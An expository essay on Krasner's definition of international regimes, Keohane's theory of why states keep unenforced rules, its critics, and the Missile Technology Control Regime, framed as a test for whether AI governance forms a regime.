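# International regimes without a governing body: Krasner's definition and whether it describes AI governance

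## What Krasner meant by an international regime

In international relations, a regime is a set of shared standards for how states and other actors behave in one area, such as trade, money or nuclear weapons. The word does not mean a government here, as it does in "the military regime". The usual definition comes from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner's introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on regimes, published in spring 1982. Researchers have since applied the idea to fields as varied as arms control, postal services and food, according to an essay on the website E-IR. Artificial intelligence is a newer candidate. Governments and companies have published principles, held summits and made commitments about it, but no world authority oversees these efforts.

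The 1982 issue took up an old puzzle about why states cooperate when they recognise no government above them. When one of them breaks its word, the others can protest or retaliate, but they have no police force to call. Realists, the scholars who start from this absence of a higher authority, expect states to look after their own power and security and to cooperate only while it suits them. Yet by 1982 many governments had more or less kept to common standards on tariffs, exchange rates and the treatment of one another's diplomats for decades. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, another article in the issue, Robert Keohane (1982) called the existence of so many such arrangements "at least an apparent anomaly" for Realist theory.

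*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) describes Krasner's definition as a collective product of a conference. *Theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1997), a survey of the field, calls it the "consensus definition". John Ruggie, who brought the term into the field in 1975, had given an earlier definition that also listed plans, "organizational energies" and financial commitments, and required that a group of states accept the whole. The 1982 definition leaves out all of these elements and does not mention states.

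### The four parts

Krasner defines regimes as sets of "implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. Trade after the Second World War illustrates all four. Its central text was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty under which the main market economies gradually lowered barriers to one another's goods.

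Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. GATT rested on the belief that open trade without discrimination between countries was valuable. Norms are standards of behaviour stated as rights and obligations. GATT's norms obliged members to practise non-discrimination and reciprocity towards each other and to move towards freer trade over time. As Keohane points out, they did not oblige anyone to adopt free trade at once. The best-known form of non-discrimination is most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a member that lowers a tariff for one partner lowers it for all.

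Rules are specific instructions to do something or not to do it. In the 1970s, for example, GATT's members revised the agreement's articles to allow special treatment for poorer countries, and the industrialised countries set up preference schemes for them. The United States insisted that the revised articles also include a "graduation" provision, under which a country would become subject to the ordinary rules as it grew richer. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making and carrying out collective choices. In trade, these were mainly the long rounds of multilateral bargaining, such as the Tokyo Round of the 1970s.

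Krasner treats principles and norms as the defining features of a regime, since many different sets of rules and procedures can serve the same norms. Keohane was less sure that norms and principles could be separated from rules. He argued that norms and rules merge at the margin, and that a broad unwritten rule looks much like a fairly specific principle. Oran Young, another contributor to the 1982 issue, later complained that the definition was "really only a list of elements" that overlap in practice. By 1989 Keohane had proposed a simpler definition, in which regimes are institutions with explicit rules that governments have agreed on for a particular set of issues.

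The lean version is easier to apply, but Hasenclever and colleagues note that an analyst who counts only rules can no longer say that a regime has kept its identity while its rules changed. The lean version also doesn't show how unevenly a regime's parts can develop. In the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, the norms on nuclear exports and verification have rules detailed enough to tell, in principle, who is complying. The norm that the nuclear powers should negotiate seriously about disarmament has remained vague, because the members never agreed on rules such as a timetable. Counting only rules would miss such partly developed norms, which may make up most of a regime in a young field.

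"Converge" is the hardest word in the definition, and Krasner does not explain how an observer would recognise convergence. At a minimum, each actor expects the others to act by the same standards and knows that they expect the same of it. Hasenclever and colleagues sort later attempts at a criterion into three groups. Young and others looked at behaviour and held that a regime exists where actors mostly follow its standards. Friedrich Kratochwil and Ruggie looked at shared understanding, which shows in how states reproach each other and excuse themselves. Keohane objected to both in 1993. He argued that nobody can look into officials' minds to measure how far they share an understanding, and that an analyst who infers an unwritten regime from regular behaviour cannot then use the regime to explain that behaviour. He proposed looking for explicit rules that governments continue to refer to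 "in an affirmative manner", even if they do not observe them scrupulously.

Hasenclever and colleagues observe that this brings Keohane close to the position he was attacking, since affirmative reference to a rule is what Kratochwil and Ruggie wanted to study. Affirmative reference is also the most usable of the criteria, because speeches, protests and official justifications are on the public record, unlike expectations.

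### More than a bargain

Krasner's definition alone would cover almost any deal, but he adds that a regime must be more than a temporary arrangement that changes "with every shift in power or interests". Following Keohane, he separates agreements, which are ad hoc and often single transactions, from regimes, which make such transactions easier.

Keohane gives an example from trade. If the United States, Japan and the European Community agree to reduce one particular tariff, GATT's principles, norms, rules and procedures already shape what they may ask for and how they bargain, so the tariff cut is "nested" inside the trade regime. In his article, Keohane develops a theory of the demand for regimes to explain why governments go to the trouble of building the larger framework instead of striking one deal after another.

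A long run of similar behaviour is not enough to make a regime either. Krasner's example comes from Robert Jervis, who wrote on security for the same journal issue. In Korea and other limited wars, the belligerents observed restraints such as "do not bomb sanctuaries", meaning the rear areas that each side left alone. Jervis denied that these restraints amounted to a regime, because they rested on short-term calculations of interest and the behaviour changed when interests and power did.

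The balance of power is a harder example of the same point, because states may behave identically whether or not a regime exists. In Kenneth Waltz's theory, states line up against whoever is strongest because the system pressures them to, and no state need accept any rule. Krasner says that this is not a regime. In Morton Kaplan's theory, the balance is a regime because it holds only if states commit themselves to rules that restrain their immediate pursuit of power, above all the rule against destroying an essential member of the system.

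Krasner holds that "some sense of general obligation" distinguishes regime-governed conduct from other conduct. The obligation he discusses at most length is reciprocity. A state that accepts it will give up a short-term advantage because it expects others to do the same for it later, even where nothing specific obliges them to. He borrows a comparison with friendship from the economist Fred Hirsch. Both friends gain over the years, but at any given moment one has probably given more than the other.

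Krasner and Keohane differ slightly on norms. Keohane regards regimes as largely the work of self-interest, so he reads "norms" as standards of behaviour, whatever an actor's reason for adopting them. If norms had to be morally binding, he argues, a regime founded on self-interest would be a contradiction in terms. Still, both men would recognise regime behaviour in a government that keeps a promise against its short-term interest this year because it wants others to keep theirs next year, but not in one that keeps a promise only when it would have done the same thing anyway.

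Krasner also doubts whether pure coordination counts as a regime. Once everyone drives on the right, little more is needed, and nobody has to believe that the right is the better side. He writes that rules without principles or norms behind them do not meet the definition. On this reading, a common technical standard is not by itself a regime, however widely companies and governments use it.

### Change, decay and the treatment of breaches

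Because principles and norms define a regime, Krasner can distinguish three things that people tend to lump together as "change".

Krasner treats new rules or procedures as a change within a regime if the principles and norms stay the same. During the 1970s, for example, private banks took over much of the lending to countries that could not cover their foreign payments. The rules changed, but the basic norm was still that access to such finance should be controlled and depend on how the borrower behaved. New principles or norms are a change of the regime itself. Before the Second World War, orthodox liberalism favoured widening the scope of the market. After the war, what Ruggie called embedded liberalism prescribed state action to contain the social damage that markets do at home. Krasner counts these as two regimes, and if actors drop the old principles without finding new ones, the area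 may be left with no regime.

Weakening is different again. A regime weakens when its parts no longer fit each other, or when actual practice drifts away from them.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. The trade preferences for poorer countries, for example, plainly broke with most-favoured-nation treatment. Northern governments presented them as a temporary departure that would end as each country "graduated", and so as a change within the regime. Speakers for the Third World, who wanted redistribution and equity to replace non-discrimination and efficiency as the basic norms, saw them as the start of a new regime. Krasner himself counts them as a sign that the liberal trade regime had weakened. He concedes that objective observation of behaviour cannot decide between these three readings. The answer depends on what the actors meant by the change and what the others accepted.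 Keohane goes further and says that such judgements "necessarily contain arbitrary elements".

Krasner's most useful illustration is the classic regime protecting foreign envoys. He says it has weakened, as shown by spies working under diplomatic cover, governments bugging embassies, terrorists murdering envoys and local police failing to protect them. But the people responsible act furtively, and he takes this secrecy as a sign that they are not directly challenging the regime's basic principles and norms. When American diplomats were seized in Tehran in 1979, the groups holding them acted publicly and with the Iranian government's approval. Iran, he writes, "violated principles and norms, not just rules and procedures". He adds in a note that its conduct may have reflected an Islamic view of international relations that entirely rejects the prevailing regime, which originated in Europe.

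Secrecy is weaker evidence of a norm than Krasner suggests, because a spy has to hide whatever anyone thinks of the norm. A government's response after discovery is better evidence. If it denies the charge, calls the act an exception or quietly withdraws its agent, it still treats the standard as valid, but not if it defends the act as right. Hasenclever and colleagues report a similar argument from Kratochwil and Ruggie, that a breach matters less than how other members interpret it and the reproaches, excuses and justifications that follow. A breach can even be the best evidence that a norm exists, if someone objects to it. But Mark Zacher, whom the survey also cites, held that standards can't be considered effective if members let glaring violations persist, or if states break the rules on the few occasions when doing so would benefit them.

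### Whether regimes matter at all

These distinctions leave open whether regimes change anything. Krasner writes that saying they do not would take "perhaps more courage than this editor possesses", but he takes the possibility seriously enough to organise his article around it.

Krasner treats regimes as "intervening variables" between what he calls basic causal variables, chiefly power and interests, and behaviour and its outcomes. Power and interests produce the regime, and the regime in turn affects what actors do. A regime matters only if this second link holds, and Krasner found three opinions on that link among the contributors to the issue.

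Holders of the conventional structural view, including Waltz and Susan Strange, deny that regimes matter. Strange, who wrote the dissenting article, argued that the concept obscures the power and interests that drive events, and that international arrangements are easily upset when either shifts. Their model is the market of economics textbooks, where self-seeking individuals respond to prices and incentives and need no common norms. On this view, anyone who knows the distribution of power can predict behaviour without referring to regimes.

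The modified structural view, which Keohane, Jervis and Arthur Stein defended, also starts from a world of self-interested states. It holds that power and interests usually determine behaviour directly, but that regimes can matter when states that pursue their own interests separately all end up worse off than they need be. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat. Regimes can also matter when uncoordinated choices would end in disaster for both sides. They cannot matter when each side wants only to widen its lead over the other, because there is no joint gain to protect. Jervis thought security comes closer to this condition than most economic affairs do, which would explain why he found so few security regimes.

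The third view is named after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist who wrote on law among nations. The Grotians, here Young, Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala, see regimes everywhere, because any lasting pattern of behaviour creates expectations. People come to expect a rebuke for departing from the pattern, and the habit becomes a norm. Hopkins and Puchala found regimes even in colonialism and great-power rivalry, and a Grotian can call the market a regime. In Krasner's summary, Grotians treat regimes as data to describe, while realists treat them as something to explain.

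The choice between these views affects whether a new field counts as a regime. Nearly every field qualifies under the Grotian view. Keohane objected that if a regime exists wherever behaviour shows a pattern, the word merely duplicates "international system". He also rejected reserving the term for cases where governments follow rules against their own interests, because the category would then be almost empty. Of these views, only the modified structural one makes it a real question whether a given field qualifies.

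It also suggests looking for evidence of a regime's influence when power or interests change, because while they stay the same, conduct will be the same whether or not the regime matters. The closing article of the issue, *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982), argues that a regime may outlast the distribution of power that created it (lag) and may alter power and interests themselves (feedback). Hasenclever and colleagues make a related distinction between effectiveness and resilience. A regime is effective if its members obey its rules and it achieves its purposes, and resilient if it holds up when circumstances turn against it. A regime can be effective without being resilient, since its members may comply faithfully with one set of norms and, after a shift in power, just as faithfully with a different one.

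Besides interest and power, Krasner lists custom, knowledge, and diffuse norms such as sovereignty as sources of regimes. His example of knowledge is quarantine. Political concerns mainly determined national health regulations until scientists identified the microbe that causes cholera and learned that mosquitoes transmit yellow fever. Governments then followed common rules based on accepted science. Krasner says that knowledge has this effect only when policy makers widely accept it, and that if only some of them do, its influence depends entirely on how powerful they are.

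### Binding authority, organisations and firms

Krasner's definition applies whether or not anyone has authority over the parties, though it is easy to misread it as requiring that nobody does. It covers both treaties and unwritten understandings, and GATT, his running example, was a treaty.

The phrase "lack of binding authority" is Keohane's, from his article in the same issue. He observed that governments frequently change, bend or break the rules of regimes, and that the rules are rarely enforced automatically. He wrote that regimes resemble contracts between parties with long-term aims, not "quasi-governments". He therefore argued that the economics of markets, where each buyer can always decline a deal, is a better guide to studying regimes than the theory of public choice, which deals mostly with binding decisions inside states.

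This is a generalisation about world politics, where Keohane calls binding decisions "relatively rare and unimportant" but does not rule them out. One of his examples is that attempts to enforce European Economic Community regulations, which were law in the member states, set off intense political fights. An arrangement with real enforcement powers would therefore be an unusual case for Keohane's theory, but it would still be a regime under Krasner's definition if it had the four parts and actors' expectations converged around them.

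Legal obligation is also separate from binding authority. A treaty legally binds its parties, but many treaties create no body with binding authority, which here means the power to make decisions that the parties must obey and that someone can enforce against them.

A regime also differs from an organisation in that it cannot act, as Hasenclever and colleagues point out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs people, responds to events and helps states put the principle of verification into practice. The agency serves the non-proliferation regime, a body of standards centred on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that also includes the guidelines of the nuclear supplier states, regional treaties and the agency's own safeguards rules. A regime by definition belongs to one area, while an organisation such as the United Nations may work across many. A secretariat or a regular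 forum can thus support a regime without being a governing body, meaning an organisation with binding authority over the actors in the area.

Krasner's definition also leaves open who the parties to a regime may be, since it refers only to "actors". He says that the actors in structural theories may be individuals, firms, groups, classes or states, although the realists in the issue took states as basic. Keohane gives an example in which the main actors were firms. Before 1939 a handful of international companies ran the oil trade under agreements made in 1928, which set where each could produce and how it should sell. Their shared principle was that competition was destructive, and their norm was that firms should not engage in it. Keohane counts this cartel as an international regime. The principle and the norm survived the Second World War, and although the ban on price-cutting by then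 showed more in the companies' practices than in formal rules, he judged that the later arrangement still met the criteria for a regime, if a weak one. On this precedent, commitments among the companies that train the most capable AI models are not disqualified merely because no government signed them. Keohane's simpler definition of 1989, which requires rules agreed by governments, would exclude them.

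### Four questions

The questions below arrange material from Krasner's article into a checklist for AI governance. Krasner offers no checklist himself, and the selection and grouping are not his.

1. **Which of the four parts exist?** This comes straight from the definition. Principles without rules, or rules without a procedure for revising them, make an incomplete regime, and it helps to know which part is missing.
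2. **Do expectations converge?** A signed text shows that the parties agreed on words. Better evidence is that they plan on one another's compliance and appeal to the standard when they argue.
3. **Has the arrangement outlasted a shift in power or interest?** Korea is the model here. An arrangement that has never met such a shift has neither passed nor failed, and anything only a few years old may well be in that position.
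4. **How do the parties treat breaches?** Concealment, excuses and protest suggest that the norm survives. Open defiance that others accept, or a breach that nobody troubles to mention, suggests that it does not.

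## Why parties keep rules that nobody can enforce

Governments spend years negotiating rules that no higher authority enforces, and then put up with the inconvenience of following them. Keohane explains why governments that pursue their own interests and respond sensibly to incentives would do this.

On the face of it, two governments that both stand to gain from a deal don't need a regime. They can simply make the deal, and a regime is one more thing to negotiate first.

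### Where one-off deals fail

Keohane takes his answer from the economics of market failure, which studies cases where people miss bargains that would have left them all better off. He starts from a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a factory soils the washing of the laundry next door. Coase showed that the two owners can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining, without a regulator, if the law settles who is liable for the damage, both sides have perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing.

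Keohane argues from the theorem that if all three conditions held, governments could settle everything deal by deal and regimes would be worthless. A regime can be useful only where at least one condition fails, and in world politics all three fail all the time. There is no world government to settle liability, information is expensive and often unobtainable, and negotiations can cost a great deal.

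Keohane expects regimes to do least in establishing legal liability. "Bits and pieces of law" do develop, but regimes do not create obligations that anyone can reliably enforce. Governments can still keep track of each other's conduct. In a footnote, Keohane compares regimes with the credit markets of medieval Europe, where merchants exchanged news and credit ratings at fairs and bourses. The ratings were a crude substitute for courts that could make a debtor pay, since a merchant with a bad name would struggle to borrow again. Reputation can work similarly among governments. A regime's rules give members a common standard for judging each other's records, and a government with a poor record will find the others warier the next time it wants something.

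Keohane expects regimes only where making deals separately takes more effort than setting up a framework and making the same deals inside it. In an invented example, a separate deal takes 10 units of effort, a deal inside a framework takes 6, and the framework takes 40 to set up. The framework then saves effort from the eleventh deal onwards. Governments should therefore want a regime if they have dozens of matters to settle, but make separate deals if they have only two or three.

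Keohane calls the number and importance of the issues in an area its "issue density" and predicts that demand for regimes rises with it. Issues in a dense area are also more closely linked. A government may be able to cut its industrial tariffs safely only if others cut their farm tariffs, or it may need a wider settlement on territorial waters before its warships can pass through a strait. Negotiators who meet under one framework can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. But Keohane concedes that these links also make a regime harder to create, as in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s.

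Poor information can prevent agreements or weaken them. A government that suspects the other side of knowing more may refuse a deal that would have suited both, like a buyer who avoids used cars because only the seller knows which ones are bad. An agreement may also encourage carelessness, as property insurance can. Some governments will sign without meaning to comply, and others will promise more than they can deliver. The states most eager to join may be the worst partners, since weak states have the most to gain from an agreement to share research and the least to contribute.

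A government therefore needs to know not only its partners' official positions but also how they see the situation privately, how badly they want the agreement and whether they would stick to it in hard times. Keohane thought that officials learned such things through the informal contacts that grew up around GATT and the postwar monetary system, where one government's officials might see another's supposedly confidential papers. He concluded that secretive governments find it harder to take part in regimes, because others cannot judge their intentions. Frequent meetings alone are little proof of cooperation. Keohane quotes Susan Strange's remark that the "soft words" of trade organisations in the 1970s coexisted with "hard deeds" by national governments.

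Even well-informed governments need the reciprocity that Krasner discusses and Keohane calls "generalized commitment", although it looks odd in a self-interested government. Without it, every package of deals would have to leave each essential member better off immediately. In a currency crisis, governments do not have time to arrange compensation for the losers.

### When cheating pays

Keohane makes his argument in words, but a small model based on the prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on detection. Two governments have promised each other restraint. In each round, each gets 3 points if both keep the promise and 1 point if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a government scores more by breaking the promise whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore break it and get 1 point each, when they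 could have had 3 each.

The rounds now continue with no known end, and once either side detects a breach, neither keeps the promise again. Each breach has probability *q* of being detected. The governments also value gains in later rounds somewhat less than gains in the present one. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today.

A breach brings 2 extra points now (5 instead of 3). If the other side detects it, the breach costs 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every later round, and the present value of that loss is 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

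*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

A government that plans to keep cheating until the other side notices faces the same threshold. The last column below repeats the calculation for a weaker temptation, where a lone breach earns 4 points instead of 5.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays | The same, with a weaker temptation |
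|---|---|---|
| Certain (*q* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One in two (*q* = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One in ten (*q* = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

With the original payoffs, a government does better by keeping its promise only if its discount rate per round is no higher than the chance of detection. If that chance is 10 percent, any government with a discount rate above 10 percent gains by cheating. Nobody in the model has authority over anyone else, and the only penalty for cheating is the loss of future cooperation.

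Monitoring matters because it raises *q*, but the payoffs matter too. Jervis, quoted in Haggard and Simmons (1987), thought cooperation was more likely when exploiting the other side is only slightly better than mutual cooperation, and when mutual competition is much worse.

Keohane adds that governments gain less from deception when they deal with each other on many issues and retaliate in one area for cheating in another. The model supports this. Suppose that the two governments have made five such promises, that each breach has an independent one-in-ten chance of detection, and that detecting any breach ends cooperation on all five. The threshold then falls from 0.91 to about 0.71, even for a government that cheats on all five at once.

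These results rest on strong assumptions. One is that a government cannot infer an undetected breach from its own payoff. In the bare game, a government that kept its promise and got 0 would know at once that the other had cheated, so detection would be certain. A low *q* makes sense only if payoffs arrive late or have many possible causes, as when a country's exporters lose sales and nobody can tell whether the cause is a rival's hidden subsidy or a bad year. The model also has no false alarms. If it did, linking five promises would be dangerous, because one false alarm would end cooperation on all five. And if both sides knew which round was the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in it, so neither would have a reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start.

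Real negotiations also involve many parties, who can comply to different degrees, and bargaining can change what the parties want. Haggard and Simmons warn that "deciding what the game is may be as difficult as solving it". An analyst who already knows the outcome can easily choose payoffs that fit it.

The same numbers show why Krasner says that pure power motives preclude regimes. Suppose that each government cares only about the difference between its own points and its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual breach is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so a government loses nothing when cooperation ends, while a lone breach gives it a lead of 5. Even perfect monitoring cannot make restraint worthwhile unless governments value future points as much as present ones. Few rivals are so single-minded. If each government subtracts only half of its rival's points from its own, restraint is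 still possible, but the patience it requires when every breach is detected rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

### Collaboration and coordination

Not every rule needs this much monitoring. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, assumed, like Keohane, that states are self-interested, and distinguished two reasons why they might give up deciding alone. The first is a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which separate decisions leave everyone worse off than necessary. The remedy is collaboration. Each party needs assurance that the others will resist the temptation to cheat, so the rules have to be formal enough to specify what counts as cooperation and cheating.

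In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want to avoid the same outcome and must coordinate to do so, like two drivers heading towards each other on a narrow road. The drivers may disagree about who should give way, but once they have settled it, neither gains by departing from the arrangement alone. Keohane notes that parties who agree from the start have every reason to reveal their preferences.

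Coordination rules can last with little or no monitoring. Krasner doubts that such rules make a regime, so wide compliance with them is weak evidence that a regime exists.

### Who supplies the rules

Governments may all want a regime and still not get one, because someone has to organise it. Keohane argues that a government will do so only if it expects to gain more for itself than it puts in. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, strong regimes therefore depend on a hegemon, a single state with far more power than the rest.

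The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known version in *The World in Depression*. As Krasner summarises it, effective leadership by one state could have prevented the depression of the 1930s. The leader would have lent money when nobody else would and bought surplus commodities that had no other market. The United States could have done this but was unwilling, and Britain was willing but unable.

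Kindleberger's hegemon is benign. It gains so much from a stable system that it pays for the system even when others contribute nothing, so the weak exploit the strong. Haggard and Simmons contrast it with a "malign" hegemon, which forces others to comply and even makes them pay for the regime. Their example is the Delian League in ancient Greece, which Athens first led by consent and gradually turned into an empire.

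The evidence for either version is thin. Haggard and Simmons report that Krasner's own 1976 study divided the history of trade since 1820 into six periods and found that the distribution of power predicted the openness of trade in only three. They also note that the American share of world trade was 13.9 percent in 1929, when the United States refused to lead, and 15.3 percent in 1960, at the height of its dominance. That small difference can hardly explain why the United States acted so differently. Share of trade is a narrow measure of power, though. Haggard and Simmons also criticize the theory's supporters for overlooking the Cold War, which gave the United States a strong reason to unite the capitalist countries.

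Haggard and Simmons credit Keohane and Duncan Snidal with pointing out that a small group of states can supply a regime without a single leader if each state gains enough from it.

The theory also implies that regimes should weaken as their hegemon declines. Krasner notes that Stein's reasoning implies the opposite, because other states have more reason to collaborate when the hegemon stops providing common benefits. Keohane thought that the regimes of the 1970s had outlasted a real loss of American power, and he explained this with Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms. In that model, conditions have to be much better to start cooperation than to keep it going. A regime that already gives governments useful contacts and information can therefore survive for a time in conditions in which nobody would have founded it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane concluded more generally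 that hegemony helps explain how regimes began, but that they need not decline when the hegemon does.

According to Haggard and Simmons, Strange and Bruce Russett replied that American decline had been exaggerated. If they were right, the survival of the postwar regimes in the 1970s is weak evidence that they were resilient, because the shift in power that would have tested them had not happened.

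Young identifies three ways a regime can arise. It may emerge spontaneously as expectations converge from many separate actions, its members may negotiate it, or an outside power may impose it. Krasner attributes the first two to self-interest. Keohane extends that explanation to the third by treating an imposed regime as one that governments accept after powerful states have narrowed their options. A weak state may join a regime that gives other members more because staying outside would be worse.

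This account does more to explain why a weak state signs an agreement than why it would feel bound by it. Keohane deliberately leaves open whether a choice made under such pressure creates any future obligation. An imposed regime may therefore have clear rules and good compliance but little of the general obligation that Krasner requires, and its members have less reason to stay once the pressure ends.

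### Strange's five dragons

Strange (1982), in *Cave! hic dragones*, doubted that studying regimes was worth the effort and warned young scholars about five problems with the concept. She thought it was a fad, imprecise, and biased towards order at the expense of change and equity. She also thought it gave a static picture of a changing world and focused too narrowly on states.

Regime research has lasted longer than Susan Strange expected when she called it a fad. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, replied that it continued an old inquiry into how states govern their common affairs. Earlier scholars had studied the charters of international organisations, then how those organisations made decisions in practice, and then what part they played in a wider process. By the early 1980s, fewer than 5 percent of the articles in the field's leading journal still concentrated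 on formal institutions. Three decades after the special issue, Young (2012) was still reviewing the research in *Regime Theory Thirty Years On*, although he asked whether it had run its course.

Longevity does not guarantee usefulness. One essay on E-IR argues that international finance before 2007 looked like a typical regime, and asks how many scholars or policy makers turned to regime theory during the crisis. E-IR's *International Regimes as Concept* suggests an answer. The 1982 contributors, including Strange, used "international regime" to name something observable in world politics, and a name cannot be expected to predict a financial crisis. Keohane's theory does make predictions, such as the one about issue density, so it is fairer to judge those.

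Kratochwil and Ruggie largely concede that the concept of a regime is imprecise. Scholars had not agreed where one regime ends and the next begins, or how much order it takes to make one. They add that better definitions can do only so much, because a regime is an analyst's construct, like "power" or "the state", and people will always dispute its boundaries. Haggard and Simmons offer a more practical remedy, which is to measure a regime's strength, scope, organisation and way of allocating resources separately. In the 1970s, for example, GATT's members complied less with some existing provisions while the Tokyo Round extended the rules to new subjects. The trade regime therefore lost strength in some areas as its scope grew, and there is no single answer to whether it was growing or declining overall.

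The charge of bias towards order is harder to answer. Ruggie argued that the trade restrictions of the 1970s were consistent with embedded liberalism, the postwar compromise between open markets and stability at home. Haggard and Simmons object that this norm is so broad that hardly any state would ever abandon it, so an analyst who uses it will nearly always find continuity. Keohane at least does not assume that order is good. He notes that members design some regimes, such as cartels and alliances, to harm outsiders, and that this harm may exceed the members' gains. But this does not solve the problem with Ruggie's norm. An analyst who relies on a norm that broad should say beforehand what conduct would show that governments had abandoned it.

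Strange's least convincing criticism is that regime theory is static. Haggard and Simmons write that most studies of regime change try to explain why regimes weaken or decay, and Kratochwil and Ruggie stress that members alter norms through their own practice. Her criticism does apply to simple games such as the one above, in which the payoffs never change.

Her charge of state-centrism applies more to the theories than to Krasner's definition, which refers only to "actors". Haggard and Simmons agreed with much of her charge. They called the neglect of domestic politics the major shortcoming of the literature, because most of the theories treat a state as a single rational decision-maker. For example, America's refusal to lead between the wars had domestic causes that a theory about the distribution of power cannot explain.

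Strange proposed studying the overlapping bargains among states, markets, companies and political institutions instead of regimes, and asking who gets what from them. Keohane could accept most of this, since he thinks regimes exist to make bargains easier. They disagree over whether a regime changes the bargain. Keohane had described an oil regime after 1945, but Haggard and Simmons doubt that British, French and American expectations converged during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington used oil as a diplomatic weapon. They argue that American interests and power explain the outcome well enough without a regime.

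### Shared meanings and circular arguments

Kratochwil and Ruggie objected that scholars defined regimes by shared expectations, which exist in people's minds, but tried to infer those expectations from conduct, which does not always match them. After the unrest of May 1968, for example, France restricted imports under emergency measures that had no basis in GATT law or in the economic facts. It asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding", and they gave it.

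Kratochwil and Ruggie took this breach as an example of a regime at work, because France thought it owed its partners an explanation and they accepted one. Other scholars treated it as cynicism, and an analyst who only counts breaches would record it as damage to the trade regime. In a game like the one above, the players can communicate only through their moves, so a detected breach ends cooperation, but governments can also ask for forgiveness and sometimes get it.

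Kratochwil and Ruggie compare such norms with the law against drunk driving, which can remain valid even if half the population breaks it. In their view, behaviour alone is enough to judge whether a norm still holds only when non-compliance is "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". They argue that norms guide and justify conduct but do not cause it in the way that a bullet through the heart causes death. They therefore wanted scholars to treat norms as variables much more sparingly, which counts against Krasner's description of regimes as "intervening variables".

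France's partners, however, may have held back because retaliation would have hurt them, whatever they thought of its excuse. Kratochwil and Ruggie accept that governments manipulate their statements, and ask only that scholars weigh these as carefully as any other evidence. One way to do this is to compare France with a country of similar importance that broke the same rule with a worse excuse. If that country's partners were just as lenient, France's excuse probably made no difference.

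Relying on conduct alone also risks the circular argument that Keohane warned against in 1993, in which compliance is taken as proof that a regime exists and the regime is then used to explain the compliance. Haggard and Simmons see this danger in the work of Puchala and Hopkins. Krasner's definition is not circular, because it refers to expectations rather than conduct, but compliance is the easiest thing to observe.

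One way to separate a regime's existence from compliance with it is to reserve the word "regime" for explicit agreements among states, much as Keohane's simpler 1989 definition does. A treaty text exists whether or not anyone obeys it, so compliance still has to be explained. Haggard and Simmons see the appeal of such a definition but admit that it risks formalism.

The other way to avoid a circular argument is to keep Krasner's definition and look for expectations in official excuses, protests and plans that predate the conduct the analyst wants to explain. Conduct is most informative where obeying a rule conflicts with a government's short-term interests, which is why Haggard and Simmons say scholars should look especially at such cases when judging a regime's strength. With this method, an analyst can also find that expectations converged but governments broke the rules anyway, which the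 circular argument would have excluded.

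## Missile export controls: a regime with no treaty and no governing body

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among 35 governments that restricts exports of missiles, large drones and the equipment for making them. The Group of Seven (G7) industrialised states announced it in April 1987, after secret talks that began in 1983. It has no founding treaty, and the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Missile Technology Control Regime*, defines it as a "policy statement" among the seven. It also has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry handles communication among the member governments, which call themselves partners (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, 2022). A volunteer chairs the regime each year, but nobody volunteered in 2010–11 or 2018–19. Because the partners have made only a political commitment,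 whereas GATT's members had signed a treaty, the MTCR is a stricter test of whether rules can work without legal obligation or binding authority.

### Principles, norms, rules and procedures

The regime's main principle is that the uncontrolled spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons threatens international peace. It rests on the causal belief that suppliers can slow this spread by withholding technology. Treaties restrict the weapons themselves, but Brockmann and colleagues point out that no treaty sets a norm against the spread of missiles. States outside the regime were therefore free to reject its principle. In 1997 Pakistan called the MTCR a cartel of industrialised countries that served only their own security. India also criticised the regime for years before joining in 2016.

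The MTCR's central norm is restraint. Its public policy statement, the *Guidelines for Transfer*, commits governments to restraint in exporting any listed item and to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of the most sensitive ones. The Guidelines also preserve each government's right to decide on exports by its own "sole and sovereign judgement".

The rules are in the Guidelines and in a control list called the Annex. Category I of the list covers the most sensitive items, chiefly complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and their main subsystems. According to an American negotiator cited in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), a fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was the strategic distance in the smallest regions where nuclear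 use seemed likely. Governments may not license exports of factories for Category I items. They have more latitude over Category II, which covers other delivery systems and a long list of parts and materials, many with civilian uses.

The partners make all decisions by consensus, normally at an annual plenary, so any one partner can block a new member or a change to the list. Between plenaries they share information, including reports of export licences they have refused, through an electronic system that France runs.

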